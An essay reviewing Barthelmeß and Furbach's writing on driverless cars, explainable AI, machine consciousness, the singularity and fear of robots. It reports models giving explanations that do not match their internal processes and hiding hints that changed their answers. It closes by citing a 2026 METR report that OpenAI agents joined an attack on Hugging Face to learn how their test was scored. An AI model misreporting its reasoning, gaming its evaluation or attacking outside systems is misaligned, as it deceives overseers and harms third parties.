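A car that keeps learning may no longer behave like the one that passed the safety test. In the passage Barthelmeß and Furbach quote, the ethics commission responded that, given the technology of the time, self-learning systems were conceivable only for functions not directly relevant to safety. Barthelmeß and Furbach think this avoids the problem.

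The commission meant "self-learning" more narrowly than the passage suggests. Read on its own, the passage seems to rule out the cars now on the road, which use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and increasingly to plan the route through traffic. Kagermann (2017), a member of the commission, distinguished in *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* between systems that update their own knowledge and systems that only result from training. In the latter case, all vehicles of one type have an identical network, which the maker periodically retrains and tests against a catalogue of traffic situations.

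Driverless taxis in American cities work broadly as Kagermann describes. The company trains a network, tests it and installs it across the fleet, and individual taxis do not change their networks while driving. This removes the worry that a car will drift away from the version that passed the test, but that version is still not fully predictable, because no catalogue can contain every situation.

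Barthelmeß and Furbach also doubt that cars can make ethical decisions because they think nobody can yet formulate social norms precisely enough for any AI system to apply them in varied situations. They point out that even simple everyday knowledge is hard to formalise. One of their examples comes from COPA, a collection of test questions. A program reads "My body casts a shadow over the grass" and has to say whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. People find this trivial, but a program based on logic needs to be given facts about light, shadows and lawns.

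Language models now answer the COPA questions almost without error and can usually tell which behaviour people would find rude or reckless, without anyone having to write the norms down as formulas. So Barthelmeß and Furbach were right that formalising norms is difficult, but wrong if they thought machines could not deal with norms in any other way. Formulas would still make proofs possible. Barthelmeß and Furbach explain elsewhere in the book that engineers can prove a train control system will never enter certain dangerous states. Nobody can prove anything comparable about whether a language model will follow social norms.

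### Kant behind the tractor

The chapter's main argument is about how people come to act freely and well. Barthelmeß and Furbach begin with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on a maxim that they could also will to become a general law. As they understand it, this means always following the same scheme, regardless of personal wishes or the particular situation. They doubt that anyone could live like this. Friedrich Schiller shared this doubt and hoped that art could make morality pleasant enough for people to follow it willingly. Barthelmeß and Furbach think his experiment largely failed, because the effect wears off when people return to everyday life.

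Barthelmeß and Furbach find a better answer in Bergson. He thought that animals live mainly by instinct and humans mainly by intelligence, which is good at measuring and taking apart lifeless things but poor at understanding living ones. For him, intuition is instinct that has become conscious of itself. It lets people grasp a situation as a whole and draw on their own memories, though they must still use intelligence to check the results. As a warning, Barthelmeß and Furbach cite the engineer in Max Frisch's novel *Homo Faber*, who trusts only calculation and has an affair with a young woman without realising that she is his daughter.

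It is easy to program a car never to cross a solid line. Barthelmeß and Furbach say such a car would act according to the categorical imperative, because it would always follow the rule exactly. A human driver who knows the road and is stuck behind a slow tractor may decide to cross the line and overtake. Barthelmeß and Furbach want researchers to model the memory, intuition and imagination behind that decision, so that AI systems can interpret rules a little more generously.

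This is a poor account of Kant. He asked people to test their maxims, the principles they act on, and "never cross a solid line" is a traffic regulation, not a maxim. A maxim can include circumstances. "I will cross the line whenever I am in a hurry" fails the test, because the driver relies on everyone else to keep to the rule. "I will cross the line to get past a broken-down lorry when I can see that the road is clear" might well pass, since everybody could act on it without making the line pointless. Britain's Highway Code contains a similar exception, which a programmer could build into a car without using Bergson's ideas. It lets drivers cross a solid line, if the road is clear, to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour or less.

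Kant also distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating is bad for business does the right thing, but Kant gave him no moral credit for it. The car falls even further short of acting from duty, because it has no maxim to examine and does not adopt the rule for itself. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant also pointed out that a doctor or judge may know all the rules and still fail to see which one fits the case. Another rule cannot solve this problem, since it too would have to be applied correctly.

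The stricter reading has some basis. In a notorious essay of 1797, Kant argued that people may not lie, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. He also held that citizens must obey the law, so he would probably have stayed behind the tractor, but out of a respect for law that a car does not have.

The practical question is whether cars should sometimes break traffic rules, as people do. Some Teslas used to roll slowly through stop signs when the junction seemed clear, as many American drivers do, but in 2022 the company recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove the feature after the safety regulator objected. German law is also stricter than Barthelmeß and Furbach would like. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it.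 This would get the car past a broken-down lorry but not past the tractor, because the car can legally continue at the tractor's speed.

Bonnefon and colleagues suggested reconsidering traffic rules and studying when automated vehicles might be justified in breaking them. That seems better than copying human intuition, at least for the common cases. People sometimes overtake on a solid line because they know the road and sometimes because they are impatient, and a system trained on their behaviour would learn from both kinds of overtaking.

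### Reasons invented afterwards

In the epilogue, Barthelmeß and Furbach argue that the more AI affects everyday life, the more people will demand explainable AI. Explainability matters especially where people work with machines, because explanations could help them trust the machines.

They raise a good objection to their own proposal, which is that people often construct their reasons only afterwards. Someone who sees a cat recognises it at once, and thinks of its fur and ears as reasons only when asked. The free will chapter gives a more dramatic example, Benjamin Libet's experiment of 1979, in which volunteers moved a hand whenever they liked and noted on a clock when they had decided to move it. The brain activity that prepared the movement had begun well before the time they noted. Psychologists have also found people giving reasons that were plainly wrong. In a study Richard Nisbett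 and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

Barthelmeß and Furbach reply that an explanation after the event could still be desirable. If an autonomous vehicle has an accident, a court or an insurer may need to know why the vehicle acted as it did.

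The example weakens the reply, because a court wants to know what caused the accident, and an explanation that merely sounds reasonable could mislead it. If the car braked late because its network misclassified a cyclist as a shadow, an explanation that it braked late out of consideration for the traffic behind would help no one. A retrospective explanation is valuable only if it matches what happened inside the machine, or if someone can check it against other evidence.

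This has become a practical problem. When Barthelmeß and Furbach wrote the epilogue, a network could not give any reasons. Language models now give reasons for anything on request, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic showed how unreliable these can be. They traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human texts, separately from learning to add.

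Another Anthropic study that year tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers slipped hints into the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

The same research offers some hope, because the researchers in the addition study found that the explanation was false by looking inside the network. In 2019 Barthelmeß and Furbach saw nothing in a network's numbers that would explain its decisions. Researchers can now sometimes interpret some of those numbers, though not yet well enough to reconstruct every decision a car makes.

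German law requires the owner of a driverless vehicle to store data such as its position, speed and software version, along with any commands from outside, when an accident or near-accident occurs. An investigator can therefore find out a good deal about what a car did, but it is still much harder to find out why, which is the explanation Barthelmeß and Furbach wanted for the court. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to an explanation of certain decisions by high-risk systems, but it leaves cars largely to the separate rules on vehicle approval.

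## What do the authors make of promises and warnings about powerful AI?

Furbach has worked in AI long enough to see it fall out of favour and recover. Researchers in the 1950s expected to solve translation, image understanding and robot control within a few decades. Expert systems raised hopes again in the 1980s. An "AI winter" followed, in which governments cut research funding and dropped large programmes such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Barthelmeß and Furbach (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?*, link the recovery to a computer's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 and Watson's win on *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

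Two titles reflect the change in the field's standing. Bürckert and Furbach's *Vom Schmuddelkind zum Fachbereich* (2011) means roughly "From grubby child to university department". A *Schmuddelkind* is a child whom respectable parents tell their own to avoid. In 2016 Furbach published "Schmuddelkind ade" ("Farewell, grubby child"), and the 2019 book's survey of AI includes parts of that article.

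### Old methods, new conditions

Barthelmeß and Furbach ask why neural networks, which had existed for decades, became successful only recently. They answer that the methods had changed much less than the conditions. Huge quantities of data had become available, manufacturers had built highly parallel chips for neural networks, and there were now narrow but important tasks for the networks to perform.

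Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. In 2012 researchers took six days to train a network of 650,000 units on 1.2 million of them. When the network was tested on new pictures, the right label was not among its five best guesses 17% of the time. Later networks got this error rate below 5%, which is better than people manage.

They describe AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2015, in the same spirit. It used a common search method that samples possible continuations of the game, because there are far too many to calculate them all. Its training beforehand made it special. A network first learned to imitate expert moves, and the program then played against itself to learn which moves helped it win.

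This explains the progress in image recognition well, but it understates the role of new ideas. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned only from the rules and its own games, so a growing supply of human data cannot explain its success. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates each word in a passage to the others and on which today's language models are based. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months, though it attributed more of the overall progress to scale.

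### A school bus made of stripes

After praising image recognition, Barthelmeß and Furbach warn how easily it goes wrong. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would fool networks trained to classify photographs or handwritten digits. One of their methods imitates evolution. A program generates more or less random patterns and feeds them to the network, which returns a confidence score for each possible label. The program keeps the highest-scoring patterns, combines and randomly alters them, and tries again. The other method calculates how to change the pixels to raise the score for a chosen label, and repeats this step many times.

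The results mean nothing to a human viewer, yet the networks classified them with more than 99% confidence. Yellow and black stripes counted as a school bus, and white noise as a lion. (The English edition of the book has 99% "accuracy", which is a slip, since the network was wrong.)

Barthelmeß and Furbach conclude that the network had learned different criteria from the ones people use. That seems right. If nothing else in the training pictures has yellow and black stripes, stripes are enough to identify a bus. This kind of network also has to divide its confidence among the labels it knows, and none of them means "nothing at all", so a high score shows only that the pattern is more like a bus than like anything else on the list.

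The experiment shows that good results on ordinary pictures don't guarantee good results on strange ones, which matters if somebody wants the system to fail. It doesn't show that such networks fail on ordinary photographs, because a program had to search for the failures. Something similar happened later in Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that professionals could not normally beat. Pelrine had learned the winning strategy from another program, which researchers had built to find the Go program's weaknesses.

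### Watson after the quiz show

The two authors are much more trusting about Watson. They explain its skill with a question about which three objects athletes throw in the decathlon. A search engine will find an article on the decathlon, but the article doesn't contain the phrase "throwing object", so a program has to infer that the answer is the discus, the shot and the javelin. Watson produced several candidate answers, scored its confidence in each, and didn't answer if the best score was too low.

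IBM then marketed the technology for other uses. Barthelmeß and Furbach give cancer research as a prominent example, saying that Watson's techniques can process the many new publications and give doctors what they need. There was already reason to doubt this when the book came out. A university audit revealed in 2017 that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent about $62 million on a Watson project before putting it on hold. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Watson had learned from a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

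The book's puzzle about the shadow on the grass, which comes just before the passage on cancer, is one reason for caution. Another is that a quiz question has one agreed answer, while specialists may disagree about how to treat a patient, and the outcome may not be clear for years.

They are similarly trusting of the Human Brain Project, a European consortium that aimed to simulate an entire human brain. It ended in 2023, after ten years, without doing so.

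### Two forecasts about thinking machines

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of conversation. Barthelmeß and Furbach remark that this prediction, like many prophecies, did not come true. They doubt that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's test, has advanced the field. Marvin Minsky disliked the contest so much that he offered $100 to anyone who could stop it. Hugh Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because the first winner of the main prize would end the contest and so collect the $100 as well.

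Turing's prediction came true about 25 years later than he expected. In 2021 Barthelmeß and Furbach wrote that the language model GPT-3 could continue a text so well that readers could hardly tell, if at all, that no human had written it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When told to play a young, introverted person who knew internet slang, GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction it did so 36% of the time, which still meets Turing's condition, since the questioners were right only 64% of the time.

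The test concerns verbal behaviour, as Barthelmeß and Furbach say, so none of this proves that GPT-4.5 thinks. They consider another of Turing's predictions more important, that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. They don't say whether it came true, but their complaint that people still argue emotionally about whether machines can think suggests that it had not.

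In the book, Barthelmeß and Furbach were too cautious about mathematics, which is close to Furbach's own specialty. Their example is Kepler's conjecture of 1611, about the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales presented a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of manuscript and several gigabytes of code and data. After four years, twelve reviewers were 99% sure that it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade putting the proof into a form that a computer could check completely. Barthelmeß and Furbach conclude that proof systems are slowly becoming an important tool in a discipline where only very talented and creative people can achieve new results.

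In Hales's project, people supplied the ideas and the computer checked them. That division of labour no longer holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But this also supports the book's recommendation to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, since a language model can propose a proof and a symbolic program can make sure that no step is wrong.

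### The singularity and artificial hips

The 2019 book discusses superhuman AI mainly in terms of the singularity, the point at which an AI has improved itself so much that people can no longer control it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers could emulate a whole human brain by 2029, and that by 2045 such systems would have changed themselves radically enough to bring about the singularity. The resulting superintelligence could then spread from Earth through the universe.

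Barthelmeß and Furbach connect the forecast with Moore's law, which they state as a yearly doubling of the transistors on a chip. They say that this growth has held for decades and that expecting it to continue does not seem unrealistic. But Gordon Moore changed the period to two years in 1975. A chip had roughly 60 components in 1965. Doubling every two years from then gives about 8 billion by 2019, close to the number in a new smartphone processor that year, while doubling every year gives more than a billion billion. Besides, researchers would still have to work out how to emulate a brain, however many transistors they had.

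Barthelmeß and Furbach are interested in where Ray Kurzweil's idea of a universe full of intelligence comes from. It reminds them of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and natural scientist who taught that humanity and the universe are evolving towards an "Omega Point" at which they become one with God. They also discuss transhumanism, the hope of extending human life and intelligence by technical means, and note that it has partly begun. One German medical report counted 137,000 artificial hip implants, and some people control an artificial arm with signals from their muscles.

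If Christians object to robots because only God may create life, why do some of them accept transhumanism? Barthelmeß and Furbach answer that transhumanists perfect an existing living being rather than make a new one, which is compatible with the Christian doctrine of creation. This distinction would not cover Kurzweil's emulated brains, which look very much like new beings.

The meaning of "singularity" also changes from one passage to another. In the essay, Barthelmess and Furbach describe it as the fusion of humans with robots and suggest that the problem of getting along with robots may then disappear. In the 2019 book it is first a loss of control, then a union of body, mind and AI. At the end of the chapter on humour it is a world in which humanity no longer plays a role, and the authors joke that AI systems will then enjoy artificial humour. These futures are very different, and someone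 who looks forward to a better hip or a longer life has no reason to welcome the last one.

### Can a theorem prover be conscious?

Barthelmeß and Furbach take machine consciousness more seriously than the singularity. They begin with qualia, the philosophical term for how an experience feels, such as seeing a rich red. Leibniz imagined that a visitor inspecting a model of a brain could watch its parts work but would never find the sensation itself. The chapter then turns to the function of consciousness, which in Baars's theatre is to bring the few relevant items out of an enormous memory. People who see a picture of a loaf of bread very briefly identify it correctly 40% of the time, but 80% if they have just seen a kitchen. AI systems that search large stores of knowledge could use a similar mechanism, and the authors think we can speak of conscious machines in this sense.

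In *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*, Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020) apply the idea to Hyper, an existing theorem prover. They connected it to ConceptNet, a network of more than 300,000 concepts. From the sentence "The dog chewed on a bone", Hyper can derive that the dog is an animal and a carnivore. It usually runs out of time before it finds a proof, leaving a list of such conclusions. Barthelmeß and colleagues argue that the system can be interpreted as conscious under both Baars's theory and Giulio Tononi's information integration theory.

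Tononi asks how a person who sees a light go on differs from a camera with a million sensors. The camera can enter a vast number of states too, but its sensors do not affect one another. To measure how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, Tononi divides it in two, feeds random signals into one part and calculates how much they affect the other. The system scores highly only if the two parts are strongly connected however it is divided.

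This theory offers doubtful support for calling Hyper conscious. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that the score depends on the physical machine, and that an ordinary digital computer would have hardly any consciousness whatever program it ran. Barthelmeß and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Patrick Spät's "gradual panpsychism", which attributes rudimentary mental properties even to bacteria and electrons. John Searle objects that consciousness cannot "spread over the universe like a thin veneer of jam", because one person's consciousness has to end where another's begins. A simpler objection is that if processing information is enough for a little consciousness, a pocket calculator has some too, so having it would hardly distinguish Hyper.

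In 2021 Barthelmeß and Furbach clarified that they credit AI systems only with some degree of awareness, not with the kind of consciousness that people and animals have. This weaker claim is easier to accept, but "conscious" is a misleading word for it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom they discuss in the 2019 book, opposes creating conscious machines because they might suffer, a worry that doesn't apply to a program that feels nothing. People already tend to treat a robot as if it had the feelings it displays, as Universität Koblenz-Landau noted when announcing the book.

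### Does it matter where a fear comes from?

Barthelmess and Furbach address danger most directly in the essay, where they write that there is "no real menace by robots" and that the fear comes from cultural history and religion. Even if their history were right, it would not follow that robots are harmless, just as a dog may bite a child who fears it because of a fairy tale about wolves.

A weaker conclusion does follow. If people who grew up with the golem would fear robots whether or not robots were dangerous, then the fear is not evidence of danger. But this leaves all the other evidence where it was. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, since they may be unable to interfere once it is running. That is an argument about machines, and nobody can answer it by pointing to Genesis.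 Wiener later even used the golem in the title of a book, *God & Golem, Inc.*

Industrialisation, one of the causes the essay gives, counts against its conclusion. It did make life worse for many workers, and to that extent people learned to distrust machines from experience. And if religious ancestry could discredit a belief, the resemblance to Teilhard would discredit Kurzweil's hopes too. Barthelmeß and Furbach rightly don't make that argument.

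The best reply on behalf of Barthelmeß and Furbach is that their essay is about why robots in films and novels so often go mad, and its examples from real life are parking aids and emergency brakes. Nobody in 2013 had reason to fear that a car's parking system would turn against humanity. They also go straight on to discuss military drones, so they clearly didn't think that all robots were harmless. The phrase "no real menace" is close to the truth as a claim about homes and roads at that time, but it can't be applied to machines that nobody had yet built.

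By 2019 the two authors put it less strongly. They grant in the introduction that serious scientists, as well as science fiction fans, predict AI that could become more powerful than humans and possibly subdue them. They set the subject aside as too distant, which is reasonable for a book on memory and art, but the first date Kurzweil predicted was only ten years away. The book also offers no technical arguments about the danger.

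In their 2021 article, Barthelmeß and Furbach ask whether people should be afraid. They believe most AI researchers want AI that supports people and cooperates with them, as translation programs and driver assistance already do. This answer is reassuring about the researchers, but it offers little reassurance about the singularity, which by definition researchers no longer control.

Their more specific warnings are better. They expect AI to take over work that only people could do before, and they explain that a language model trained on prejudiced texts will reproduce the prejudice. They also mention an initiative against "war by accident" and add that AI-based decision systems are hard to control and, because they react so fast, hard to correct. Yet they end the article by saying that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. That fits badly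 with their point in the 2019 book that nobody can foresee in detail what a learning system will do, since such a system might cause harm that no user intended.

Furbach's later work turned to other subjects. His University of Koblenz homepage in 2024 lists articles from 2021 and 2022 on consciousness and the limits of AI, and a forthcoming book on AI for teachers, but no title about AI escaping human control. That possibility has since become less remote. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how their own test was scored. The attack fell far short of subduing humanity, but it is the kind of danger Wiener described, and it happened without robot bodies or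 a wish to rebel.
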